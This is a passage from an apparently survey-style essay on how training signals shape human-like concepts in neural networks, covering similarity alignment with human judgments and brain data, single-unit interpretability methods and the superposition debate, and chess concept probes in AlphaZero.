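RotNet has by far the coarsest training signal here and the lowest score before the transformation. An image's rotation depends little on what kind of thing it shows, so this result is consistent with Mehta and Bonner's finding that training on eight pixel-based classes was worse than no training. The contrastive networks, which have the finest signal, scored below the classifier before the transformation but caught up after it. They apparently contain about as much information about how humans judge similarity as the classifier does, but give it less weight.

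Even in these comparisons, the models differ in more than the training signal. The study includes two versions of ResNet-152, both trained with cross-entropy loss on the same 1,000 categories but with different recipes. After the transformation, one scored 50.7% and the other 56.0%, a gap about as large as the one between Barlow Twins and SimCLR.

Image-text networks reached about 60% to 61% after the transformation, more than any network trained on ImageNet alone. A very large transformer trained on category labels, with about 30,000 classes and some three billion photographs, also reached 61%, so the variety of the images, rather than the captions, could explain the high scores of both kinds of network. The image-text networks scored about the same whether they had learned from 400 million images or 6.6 billion, so more images do not seem to help indefinitely. Muttenthaler and colleagues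 therefore doubt that more data alone will close the remaining gap.

Basic-level labels gave no advantage on this test. After the transformation, the AlexNet trained on ecoset matched human judgments on 51.3% of triples, compared with 53.8% for the one trained on ImageNet. Ogg and colleagues found the opposite for the same pair of networks, but they used only 55 objects and did not transform the activity patterns.

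Networks trained on ImageNet did worst on triples in which people's choices depended on how animal-like the objects were, and image-text networks did well. This is surprising given how many animal categories ImageNet has. The labels may be too fine, since they don't indicate which categories are animals. But image-text networks are also trained on far more varied pictures of animals, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

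### Predicting brain responses

Supervised and self-supervised networks differ less in how well they predict brain activity. *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models* (Conwell et al., 2021) scored 72 networks against fMRI recordings from 16 regions of the human visual system. Even large differences in design had very little effect on the scores. The training task had clear effects, but classification and self-supervision both did relatively well. According to Takahashi and colleagues, a larger 2024 study by Conwell's group found that networks with supervised, self-supervised and image-text training were about equally similar to human visual representations.

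Some neuroscientists have concluded that the visual system may not need category labels to develop as it does. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* (Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) bases its framework on contrastive learning. The ventral stream is a chain of brain areas that ends in high-level visual cortex and has long been associated with recognising objects. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, 2024) reports that contrastive networks develop units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, although few are selective for bodies. The finest possible training signal can therefore produce some of the broad divisions found in the brain.

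Networks with similar scores can still miss aspects of how the brain represents objects. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, used RSA to compare 14 networks with human fMRI data. None fully captured how higher visual areas represent real objects, and the results were similar regardless of design or training.

The networks may have similar scores because the comparison mostly measures what they have in common. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) identified the dimensions that recur most widely across networks with different designs, tasks and training images. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of these dimensions hardly changed its RSA score with the brain. If so few shared dimensions account for most of the score, details that only some training signals add can have little effect on it.

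The training images that work best for predicting neurons also differ from those that work best for predicting judgments. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* compares networks of two designs trained on four image collections. Networks trained on ImageNet's roughly one million photographs predicted neural responses significantly better than networks trained on the other collections, which included CLIP's 400 million captioned images and 3.5 billion Instagram images. On the odd-one-out task, CLIP did better after the linear transformation.

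### Matching objects without their names

Takahashi and colleagues tested whether a network's distances alone are enough to identify each object. Their study covers 24 trained networks and three untrained designs. The algorithm assigns human objects to network objects so as to minimise

Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

where D_ij is the distance people perceive between objects i and j, D′_kl is the network's distance between k and l, and Γ_ik is the share of human object i that the algorithm assigns to network object k.

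Suppose people place a dog and a cat 1 unit apart, with the dog 4 units from a truck and the cat 5. If a network has the same three distances, the correct assignment has an error of zero. Swapping the dog and the cat leaves the distance between them correct but makes each distance to the truck wrong by 1, so the squared errors sum to 2. If the network instead puts both animals 4.5 units from the truck, the correct and swapped assignments have the same error. The algorithm can then identify the truck, but without the small difference in the animals' distances to it, it can't tell the dog from the cat.

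The search can get stuck in poor solutions, so Takahashi and colleagues ran it 500 times for each network and kept the solution with the smallest error. Random guessing would correctly match an average of one object in 1,854.

| Training | RSA correlation with people | Correct object, best networks | Correct category, best networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and captions (CLIP) | about 0.5 | about 20% | about 50% |
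| ImageNet labels | about 0.4 | about 10% | over 40% |
| Contrastive | about 0.4 | chance | chance, about 15% |
| Filling in missing patches | about 0.1 | chance | chance |

Many other CLIP networks and classifiers were near chance on this measure. Takahashi and colleagues therefore also reported the solution with the most correct matches among the 500. That solution matched about 10% of objects correctly for most networks trained with labels or captions, compared with 1.5% for the best self-supervised network. Picking it requires knowing the correct matches, but the chance level accounted for the same selection.

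The strongest evidence that labels matter comes from networks trained first without labels and then with them. SimCLR networks were at chance after self-supervised training, but some reached about 10% after further training on ImageNet labels. The design and photographs were the same in both stages. The size of the data set doesn't explain CLIP's lead, since one of its three best versions learned from only about 12 million captioned images.

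Takahashi and colleagues attribute the difference to linguistic information, in which they include category labels. But labels also specify which photographs belong together, and they would do that just as well if the classes had numbers instead of names. Mehta and Bonner's networks trained on classes derived from DINOv3 would be a useful test, because humans didn't name those classes.

The contrastive networks were better organised than their matching scores suggest. When Takahashi and colleagues grouped each network's activity patterns into clusters, the clusters from contrastive networks resembled the human categories about as closely as those from classifiers did. In the most favourable solutions, the contrastive networks also assigned about 25% of objects to the right category. They seem to form roughly the right groups but arrange them differently from people, so the algorithm can't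 easily match each group to its human counterpart.

### Why the measures disagree

The features that vary most in the activity patterns dominate an RSA score. A linear transformation of the same patterns can amplify features that vary little, which is how SimCLR caught up with the classifier. Unsupervised matching does not amplify those features, and a small error in the distances can turn a correct match into a wrong one.

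*Representation Biases* explains why features can vary by different amounts. Networks tend to represent some features more strongly than others, depending on how complex a feature is and how common it is in the training data. The strength of a feature is therefore a poor guide to its importance, and comparing raw distances can be misleading. This also affects comparisons between training signals, because networks trained with different signals may learn the same features at different strengths.

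The comparison also depends on which human judgments are used. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that THINGS encourages people to judge by meaning, which favours networks trained with words. Self-supervised networks can do very well when the judgments are about shape. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* used a DINOv3 network to predict how dissimilar people judge quadrilaterals to be. The network predicted these judgments so well that a model built from explicit geometric properties added nothing useful.

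Even measures of the same networks can conflict. *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* compares over 200 networks with macaques, children and adults on three matching tasks. As the tasks became more abstract, the choices of both the networks and the monkeys moved further from those of human adults. Yet RSA showed that the networks shared structure with every human group.

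A ranking of training signals therefore holds only for the measure and human data used to produce it. Mehta and Bonner ranked CLIP and DINOv3 below networks trained on eight classes when they applied RSA without reweighting to THINGS data.

### When data, size and objective vary together

Comparing more networks doesn't remove the effects of training data if the data vary with the objective. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) examined 64 vision networks on 23 image collections. Only image-text networks were trained on the largest datasets, and none of these networks was trained on ImageNet alone. All the networks trained on the larger ImageNet-21k were supervised. Statistical adjustment can't fully separate the effect of captions from the effect of the images that came with them if no network in the sample was trained on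 one without the other.

Ciernik and colleagues compared networks with one another, not with people. For each image collection, they measured how similarly the two networks in each of 2,016 pairs arranged the images. They then correlated these similarities with those for the same pairs on another collection. The average correlation was 0.76. Correlations were highest for pairs of self-supervised networks and lowest for pairs made up of a supervised network and an image-text network.

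Their preferred explanation is that labels and captions tie a network's features to particular categories, so the features work less well on images of other things. Another possible explanation is that they took the self-supervised networks' activity from a layer further from the training task. In either case, how two networks compare on everyday photographs can fail to predict how they compare on medical scans or aircraft. Rankings based on the everyday objects in THINGS may also not hold for other kinds of images.

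A cleaner test keeps the images and the network the same and changes only the training target. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran such a test with artificial images in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*. For each image, a graphics program placed one of 548 objects, from 117 categories, at a random position and angle in front of a random background. Because the program controlled every detail, the researchers could train copies of ResNet-50 to estimate the object's distance, position or rotation instead of naming its category.

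Each network received a score from 0 to 1 for how well its activity predicted neural responses in four areas of the ventral stream. The network trained only to estimate distance scored 0.399, the one trained on 117 categories scored 0.412, and an ordinary ImageNet network scored 0.430. A network trained without categories can thus match these brain areas almost as well as one trained with them.

The distance network has a single output, but its signal isn't especially coarse. If it has 100 distinguishable distances, each one carries up to 6.6 bits, nearly as much as a choice among 117 categories (6.9 bits). The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of the signal's content than about the effect of its granularity.

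Xie and colleagues found that the networks trained on different targets learned very similar representations, except in the last few layers. They suggest that a network learns properties of the images that it isn't trained to predict, as long as those properties vary. To test this, they trained networks to estimate distance, position or rotation, using images from either one category or many. When the training images came from many categories, a linear classifier could predict an object's category more accurately from the intermediate layers, even though the networks were never trained to predict category.

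This could also explain why, in their study, networks trained to name categories matched the brain better as the number of categories rose from 2 to 117. The collections with fewer categories also showed fewer kinds of object, so the improvement may not have come from finer labels. Mehta and Bonner, who kept the photographs the same, found no advantage for finer labels when they used RSA to compare their networks with high-level visual cortex.

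The networks trained on spatial targets predicted primate behaviour less well than the category networks, although the behavioural test was object naming, which favours networks trained to name objects. On five further sets of recordings from high-level visual cortex, the spatial networks did significantly worse on two and better on one. Xie and colleagues relied mainly on regression, which reweights a network's features, so RSA might reveal larger differences.

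### Training on human judgments

THINGS mixes broad and fine distinctions in a single score, while the Levels data set separates them, using odd-one-out choices from 473 people. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) collected these choices for *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* and used them to test networks before and after training on human-like judgments.

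| Type of triple | Agreement among people | Networks before | Networks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| One category | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Two categories | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% |

Networks can score above the rate at which people agree with one another because their answers are compared with the majority choice, which is more reliable than any one person's. The networks were already good at picking the odd image out when the other two shared a category. They did much worse when all three images came from different categories, since the answer then depends on how broad groups relate to one another. On these triples, a transformer trained on category labels scored 36%, barely above guessing. DINOv2, a self-supervised network, scored 57%, the best result before the extra training.

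This supports the idea that fine labels teach a network to tell categories apart, but little about which categories are related. Self-supervised training doesn't necessarily have the same weakness, although its signal is even finer. However, DINOv2's lead may not be due to its training objective, because it also learned from different images than the transformer did.

The extra training used SigLIP, a large image-text network, as a teacher. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues first fitted a linear transformation to make SigLIP's similarities predict human choices on THINGS, including how uncertain people were. The transformed teacher agreed with people on 61.7% of triples. The researchers then used this teacher to sort ImageNet's photographs into clusters, and drew triples with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. They trained other networks to reproduce the teacher's probabilities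 for each possible choice.

*Getting aligned on representational alignment* describes an earlier method that also trained on human odd-one-out choices and added a contrastive loss to preserve the fine structure a network had already learned. The newer method instead penalises large changes to the network's weights. Without a safeguard like these, a network could improve its broad groupings by discarding the differences within them.

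After this training, photographs from the same broad category tended to move closer together, and those from different categories further apart. In the transformer trained on labels, for example, lizards were at first close to some plants and fruits that shared their colour, texture or background, but then moved towards other animals. The networks also became uncertain about the triples that people took longer to judge. For triples from three categories, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

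A single choice among three images carries at most 1.6 bits, though the teacher's probabilities convey more. Because of how the triples were drawn, most of them also concern broad groups. Adding a fairly coarse signal to a network that already represents fine distinctions can therefore make it considerably more human-like. But the signal came from a teacher fitted to human judgments, so the experiment doesn't show that networks would find the human hierarchy by themselves. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues also looked at cases where a network trained this way disagreed with a baseline without the human alignment. Every participant agreed more often with the human-aligned network.

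Learning the broader structure generally did not make the networks worse at practical tasks. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tested how well networks could learn new classes from a single labelled photograph each, using ten image collections that included species of birds and flowers. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On a collection of pet breeds, DINOv2's accuracy was 2.7 times as high as before, even though the added training had mostly concerned much broader distinctions than those between breeds.

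## Human concepts found in single units of weakly supervised networks

Similarity scores describe a whole layer, and a layer can score well without any part of it corresponding to *lamp* or *dog*. Since 2014, researchers have also searched for named concepts in single units. Many of the units they found respond to things that are not in the training labels, so they are useful evidence of what a network learns beyond its labels.

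In a convolutional network, a unit usually means one filter, whose output maps where its pattern occurs in the photograph. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) also counts as a unit any single number that depends on the input, such as a weighted sum of many neurons.

### Matching a unit to a concept

The simplest way to identify a unit's concept is to look at the images that activate the unit most strongly. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, showed online workers the top 60 images for each unit, cropped to the region the unit responded to. The workers named the common theme and marked the images that did not fit it. In each layer, about 60% of units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their images.

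Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the matching. They assembled Broden, a collection of images in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, most of them by outlining the exact region. For each unit, they selected the positions where its activation was in the top 0.5% for the whole collection, then compared these positions with the outlines for every concept. The score is the intersection over union:

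IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

where M is the region the unit selects in an image, L is the outline of the concept, and the sums run over the images.

Suppose three photographs are each divided into small squares. In the first, a lamp covers 6 squares and the unit selects 8, of which 4 lie on the lamp, so the union is 10. In the second, a lamp covers 5 squares and the unit selects none, so the union is 5. The third has no lamp, but the unit selects 5 squares on a candle, so the union is again 5. The intersections sum to 4 and the unions to 20, so the unit's score for *lamp* is 4/20, or 0.20.

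Bau and colleagues gave each unit its best-scoring concept and called the unit a detector if the score was above 0.04. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, the philosopher Freiesleben (2023) objects that this threshold is surprisingly low and that even the best examples reach only about 0.30. If the selected region and the outline are equally large, a score of 0.04 means they share less than 8% of their area.

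The formula accounts for some of the low scores. A unit can select only 0.5% of all positions, so if a concept covers 5% of them, a unit that selects only positions within that concept still cannot score above 0.10. A unit that selected positions at random would score about 0.005. However, keeping the best of 1,197 concepts raises the score a unit can get by chance.

To address this problem, Bau and colleagues ran a control experiment in which they replaced the 256 units of a layer with 256 random mixtures of those units, using a rotation of the activity space. For example, rotating just two units, one for beds and one for lamps, could give one mixture that responds to both objects and another that responds to the difference between them. The mixtures contain the same information as the original units and went through the same matching procedure, but they matched 80% fewer distinct concepts.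 The long list of concepts therefore does not explain most of the original matches.

### Objects from scene labels

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues trained a network similar to AlexNet on 2.4 million photographs, each with one of 205 scene labels such as *bedroom* or *bookstore*. Each label carries at most 7.7 bits and does not name or locate any object. Yet 15 of the 256 units in the last convolutional stage detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps. Each lamp detector responded to a particular type of lamp. A network of the same design trained on ImageNet's object categories developed detectors for fewer kinds of object.

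Training on scene labels favors object detectors because scenes consist of loosely arranged objects. A bed can stand almost anywhere in a bedroom, so a filter that detects beds at any position identifies bedrooms more reliably than a template of the whole room. Many scenes also share objects. A lamp detector can raise the score for *bedroom* and lower the score for *beach*, so training on either label can strengthen the detector.

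To check which objects the network relied on, Zhou and colleagues removed pieces of each photograph one at a time, always choosing the piece whose removal lowered the correct scene's score the least. They stopped when the network misclassified the photograph. The smallest version of a bedroom photograph that the network still recognised contained the bed in 87% of cases, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. For bookstores, a bookcase remained in 96% of cases.

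The labels also seem to influence which objects get detectors. The number of units that detected an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appeared in a set of annotated scenes, and 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it was the most informative clue. This fits the patch model of Hong and colleagues, in which a network learns mainly the features that determine its labels. The correlations also suggest that training on the same photographs with different scene categories would have produced different object detectors.

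### Scene labels, object labels and no labels

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, examined a VGG network trained on 365 scene categories. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 classes of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit detected airplanes, although the labels included only places such as *hangar* and *runway*. A unit can be a fairly good detector even with a low overlap score. This unit's overlap with airplane outlines was only 0.09, but a threshold on its strongest response separated ImageNet's airplane photographs from the other categories with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

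The 2017 study compared training signals using AlexNet and close variants of it. Training on 365 scene categories produced the largest number of distinct concepts, more than training on ImageNet's 1,000 object categories. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of classes, because the training photographs differed too. Counting distinct concepts may also favour scene training. For example, the ImageNet network that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues inspected had 15 units for dogs, which Network Dissection would count as one concept.

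Networks trained on self-supervised tasks developed many texture detectors but few object detectors. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) tested 12 such networks, whose tasks included colouring grey photographs, solving jigsaw puzzles and predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. The colouring network had almost no colour detectors because its inputs contained no colour. The sound network had some object detectors, perhaps because recognising people and cars helps to predict sounds. A network that learned to write captions, which mention objects but not their locations, developed many object detectors.

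Bau, Zhu and colleagues asked whether object units depend on labels for hundreds of types of scene. They studied generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. The photographs had no individual labels, but all had been selected to show kitchens. In one middle layer of the generator, 19 units matched objects, 41 parts, 6 colours and 1 a material.

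These units also affected the output. In a generator trained on pictures of churches, switching off 20 tree units removed more than half of the tree pixels and left other objects in place. Switching on door units added doors to buildings, but not to trees or the sky. A network can therefore form units that correspond to objects without hundreds of scene labels.

### Outlines in DINO and multimodal units in CLIP

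Results from the early self-supervised tasks did not generalize well to later ones. In 2021, Caron and colleagues introduced DINO, which trains a vision transformer to give matching outputs for different crops of the same photograph. In a transformer, each patch of the image draws on the other patches with weights called attention. An extra summary position also draws on the patches and supplies the output for the whole image. When Caron and colleagues plotted this position's attention in the last layer, the plots showed the outline of the main object much more clearly than those from a transformer trained on category labels.

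One plausible reason is that two crops of a photograph often show parts of the same object, so features of that object help the network match them. An outline of a dog shows that the network separates the dog from its background, but not that it groups the dog with other dogs.

Individual units in CLIP respond to very different images of the same concept. Goh, Cammarata and colleagues reported in 2021 that one unit responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". CLIP's training encourages such units because captions use the same words for photographs and drawings. But because CLIP also links objects with writing, it made errors that a person would be unlikely to make. When the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

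### From matching a concept to using it

A unit can respond to snow even if the network doesn't use that unit to recognise snowy scenes. Freiesleben therefore sets two conditions for saying that a unit represents a concept. The unit must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing the unit must change the concept's role in the network's predictions. Overlap scores test only the first condition.

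Bau, Zhu and colleagues set units in the scene classifier to zero, without retraining it, and measured how accurately it could still tell ski resorts from all other scenes, where chance is 50%. The four units whose removal lowered this accuracy the most detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed, out of 512 | Accuracy on *ski resort* |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
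| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All but the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Across all 365 scenes, removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average.

These results help explain earlier, weaker ones. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) discusses a finding that removing class-selective units harms overall accuracy no more than removing other units. But overall accuracy may barely change even when the removal does harm. Removing the 20 ski-resort units lowered accuracy over all scenes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Freiesleben also points out that removing single units usually has small effects, and that one network had up to 37 units for airplanes. Similar units may make up for the loss of one, so researchers need to remove them together.

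Even so, the ski-resort experiment falls short of Freiesleben's second condition, because the researchers selected units for their effect on *ski resort* and then looked up which concepts those units matched. They did find that units important to many scenes matched concepts better. A more direct test would be to remove all the units that match *snow* and check whether the network stops reacting when snow is added to or taken out of a photograph.

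The name given to a unit may also be wrong. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) notes that where people see a plane, a network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, a unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls. Of the 117 units whose concept changed, 47 moved to one with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture, 18 to one with similar colours and only 13 to a similar type of object. Some units named after objects may therefore respond mainly to a shape or texture that the object happens to have.

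Conversely, a network can use a concept that no single unit matches. Zhou, Bau and colleagues rotated one layer of a scene classifier and retrained the layers above it. Accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without rotation. Rotation also leaves the Euclidean distance between any two activity patterns unchanged, so a layer can match human similarity judgments equally well whether or not its individual units match human concepts.

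### Do most units have one main job?

By 2023, many researchers had given up on understanding networks through single neurons. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more concepts than they have neurons by using each neuron to help represent several concepts.

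Sparse autoencoders, which Demircan and colleagues used to find single-concept units in CLIP, became the usual remedy. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes the method for image networks. The autoencoder converts a layer's activity h into a much longer list of numbers, z = ReLU(W(h − b)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and W and b are learned during training. A second matrix reconstructs h from z. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the total activity in z, so most entries in z are zero for any given image.

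The paper also warns that top images can mislead when a feature does not correspond to one place in the image. A more basic problem, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), is that sparse autoencoders, probes and other methods can give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. A readable feature is therefore weak evidence of learning unless researchers compare it with features from an untrained network.

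In 2026, several groups returned to studying individual neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In October, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition. Cammarata now holds that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, where a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative.

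Cammarata also trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. In small networks, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. The breadth of a unit's concept therefore depends on the size of the network as well as on its training signal. In related work from 2017, Network Dissection found that increasing the number of units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 produced many more distinct concepts, although a further increase to 2,048 added few.

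*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical follow-up, tests whether descriptions of neurons are good enough to predict their behaviour. AI agents wrote the descriptions, and a second model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The predictions were 95% accurate, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated, but some mixed several.

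In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of only what activates them. They found neurons making two unrelated contributions at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. Although its inputs mix religion with computer security, its output serves one function, producing a name, which people would hardly call a concept.

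Cammarata's essay remains in dispute. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) later tested 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but a greater number of them, for each word or word fragment. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This increase makes any one prediction harder to explain fully, but the tests did not examine whether each neuron has one job.

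The new work is indirect evidence about the effect of granularity, because the language models learned to predict the next word, a fine-grained signal, and Cammarata's image networks kept InceptionV1's training data. If these networks' neurons are as readable as Goodfire and Anthropic argue, the same methods could show whether a network trained on eight broad classes has units for *dog* and *truck* or only for *animal* and *vehicle*.

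### Concepts that people have not named

Network Dissection can find only concepts that are on its list. Räz compares this to choosing the best explanation from a bad lot, where even the best candidate may be false. Human raters judged 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet to be interpretable. The automatic labels acceptably described 71% of these units, and descriptions written by people acceptably described 91%. The method therefore missed some familiar concepts, either because the list lacked them or because the matching was wrong.

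Letting people write their own descriptions widens the search, but they still look for themes they can put into words. In the scene network of Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 115 of the 256 units in the last convolutional stage did not detect objects. The researchers suggest that these units may be unfinished or represent textures and parts. Adversarial examples are images with small changes that fool a network. Freiesleben cites evidence from them that networks also rely on patterns that predict the label well but that people do not use. Freiesleben suspects that useful concepts of this kind outnumber human ones.

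The same bias affects tests for chess concepts in game-playing agents and descriptions written by language models, which learned their vocabulary from people. Testing whether a description predicts new activity, as Tigges and colleagues do, exposes descriptions that fit only a few chosen examples, but it can't show that a person would have drawn the same boundary. Units that match no human concept are as important as those that do when assessing the claim that networks converge on human concepts, and a count of detected concepts leaves them out.

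## Agents trained only on reward

Most of the networks discussed so far learned from labels, captions or photographs that people chose, so human concepts may have entered through the training data. An agent that starts with random weights and learns a game from reward alone receives much less human input. (Developers also train language models with reward, but only after the models have learned from human text.) If such an agent still develops concepts that people use, those concepts probably come from the structure of the game.

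### How a reward changes intermediate representations

Many agents use one network with two outputs. The policy output gives each action a probability, and the value output estimates how much reward will follow. Both are computed from the same earlier layers, so training either one shapes the representations in those layers.

Training moves the value estimate for each situation towards the reward the agent later collects. That reward acts much like a coarse label. A hopeless opening and a hopeless endgame have the same target even though the boards look nothing alike, and the value loss does not directly train the network to separate them.

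Policy learning makes finer distinctions than value learning. After an action, the training algorithm calculates its advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than the value estimate predicted. Suppose the agent estimates a 70% chance of success before a jump and an 80% chance just after it. The advantage is 0.10, so training makes a jump more likely in that situation. In the simplest algorithm, the update is the one that the class label *jump* would produce, multiplied by 0.10. A negative advantage reverses the update and makes the action less likely. Training therefore tends to make the network's representations of two situations more different if they call for different actions, even if the agent is equally likely to win from both.

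The agent in this example gets feedback after every action during the game, from changes in its own value estimates. Many algorithms also discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, a reward of 1 counts as 0.99 if it is 10 steps away and 0.90 if it is 100 steps away, so a fixed reward becomes a target that varies with distance.

### Denser targets from self-play and search

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, without any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues examined the chess network in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). A longer preprint of the same title (2021) has more detail on the training.

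Each position from a self-play game provides two targets, the game's final result and a set of move probabilities from a search. Before each move, the program explores possible continuations 800 times, using the policy to pick promising moves and the value to judge the positions they lead to. Better moves get more visits and therefore higher probabilities, which the policy learns to match using a cross-entropy loss.

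The result of a game (win, draw or loss) carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. In a position with 25 legal moves, identifying the best one takes up to log₂ 25 ≈ 4.6 bits. Training samples up to 30 positions from each game, so the moves can provide up to 139 bits, almost 90 times as much as the result. The probabilities of the other moves add more information. The policy has 4,672 outputs, one for each conceivable move, so it is a finer classifier than a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

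This extra detail comes from computation using the rules of chess and the network's own estimates, not from people. The game results are also partly estimates, because in 80% of games a side resigns if its expected score falls to 5% or less.

Self-play also keeps the results informative, because a game between equals is harder to predict. By contrast, AlphaZero after 32,000 training steps won all 100 games against its version from 16,000 steps, so results between those two carry almost no information. AlphaZero is therefore a good test of whether human concepts can arise without human data, but we can learn little from it about whether one or two bits per game are enough.

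### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that assigns a number to a chess position. A concept can be either present or absent, such as whether a player still has both bishops, or graded, such as mobility, a score for how freely the pieces can move. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers wrote human chess knowledge into its evaluation function. The researchers added 116 of their own.

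Using positions from 100,000 recorded human games, they trained a linear probe for each concept on each of the network's 20 blocks of layers, at many stages of the network's training. They penalized probes for using many of a block's 16,384 activations, which made it harder for a probe to construct the concept itself rather than read it from the network. For graded concepts, the score is r², the share of the concept's variance that the probe explains in new positions.

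The controls were probes on the raw board, on the network before training, and on random labels. The random-label probes scored zero everywhere. Some concepts, such as each side's number of pieces, were already readable from the raw board, so finding them in the network is not evidence that it learned them. Many others scored low on both the raw board and the untrained network, and training made them easier to read.

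For many concepts, the scores stayed low until about 32,000 of the million training steps and then rose quickly. In the trained network, scores rose over the early blocks and typically levelled off after the tenth. Stockfish's overall assessment of a position is a demanding example because it combines material, king safety, mobility and other factors. From 64,000 steps onwards, the probe after ten blocks explained over 75% of the variance in this assessment. A second training run gave similar results.

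Whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move became more readable with depth, but Stockfish's scores for threats and material imbalance were most readable in an early block and less so in later ones, perhaps because later layers use this information without keeping it in a linear form. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. A probe on the last layer alone can therefore miss human concepts that the network computes in earlier layers.

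Some concepts never became readable in AlphaZero, many of them about pawns. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the penalty on probes may be partly responsible, because a board usually has more pawns than any other type of piece, so a probe for a pawn concept has to draw on more activations.

The probes' largest errors included 12 predictions of Stockfish's score that were far too favourable to White. In all 12 positions, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because its search handles them separately. AlphaZero's network has apparently learned to look ahead a little on its own.

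A probe can detect a concept that the network doesn't use to evaluate positions. McGrath and colleagues therefore also tested how well concepts predict AlphaZero's value estimate. When they predicted it using only the difference in the number of each type of piece, they recovered relative piece values close to the conventional ones after 128,000 training steps. Material became important early, while king safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps. These results link the concepts to the network's output but don't establish that they cause it, because the researchers did not alter the activations.

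Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, reached similar conclusions from the games before seeing the other results. He thought the version after 16,000 steps evaluated material poorly, while the one after 32,000 evaluated it well but underestimated attacks on the king.

AlphaZero's choice of moves varied between training runs, however. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. Two runs of AlphaZero gave one of these replies a probability of about 90%, and two gave it less than 8%. Networks can therefore learn the same concepts, such as material, and still choose different moves, especially when the options earn nearly the same reward.

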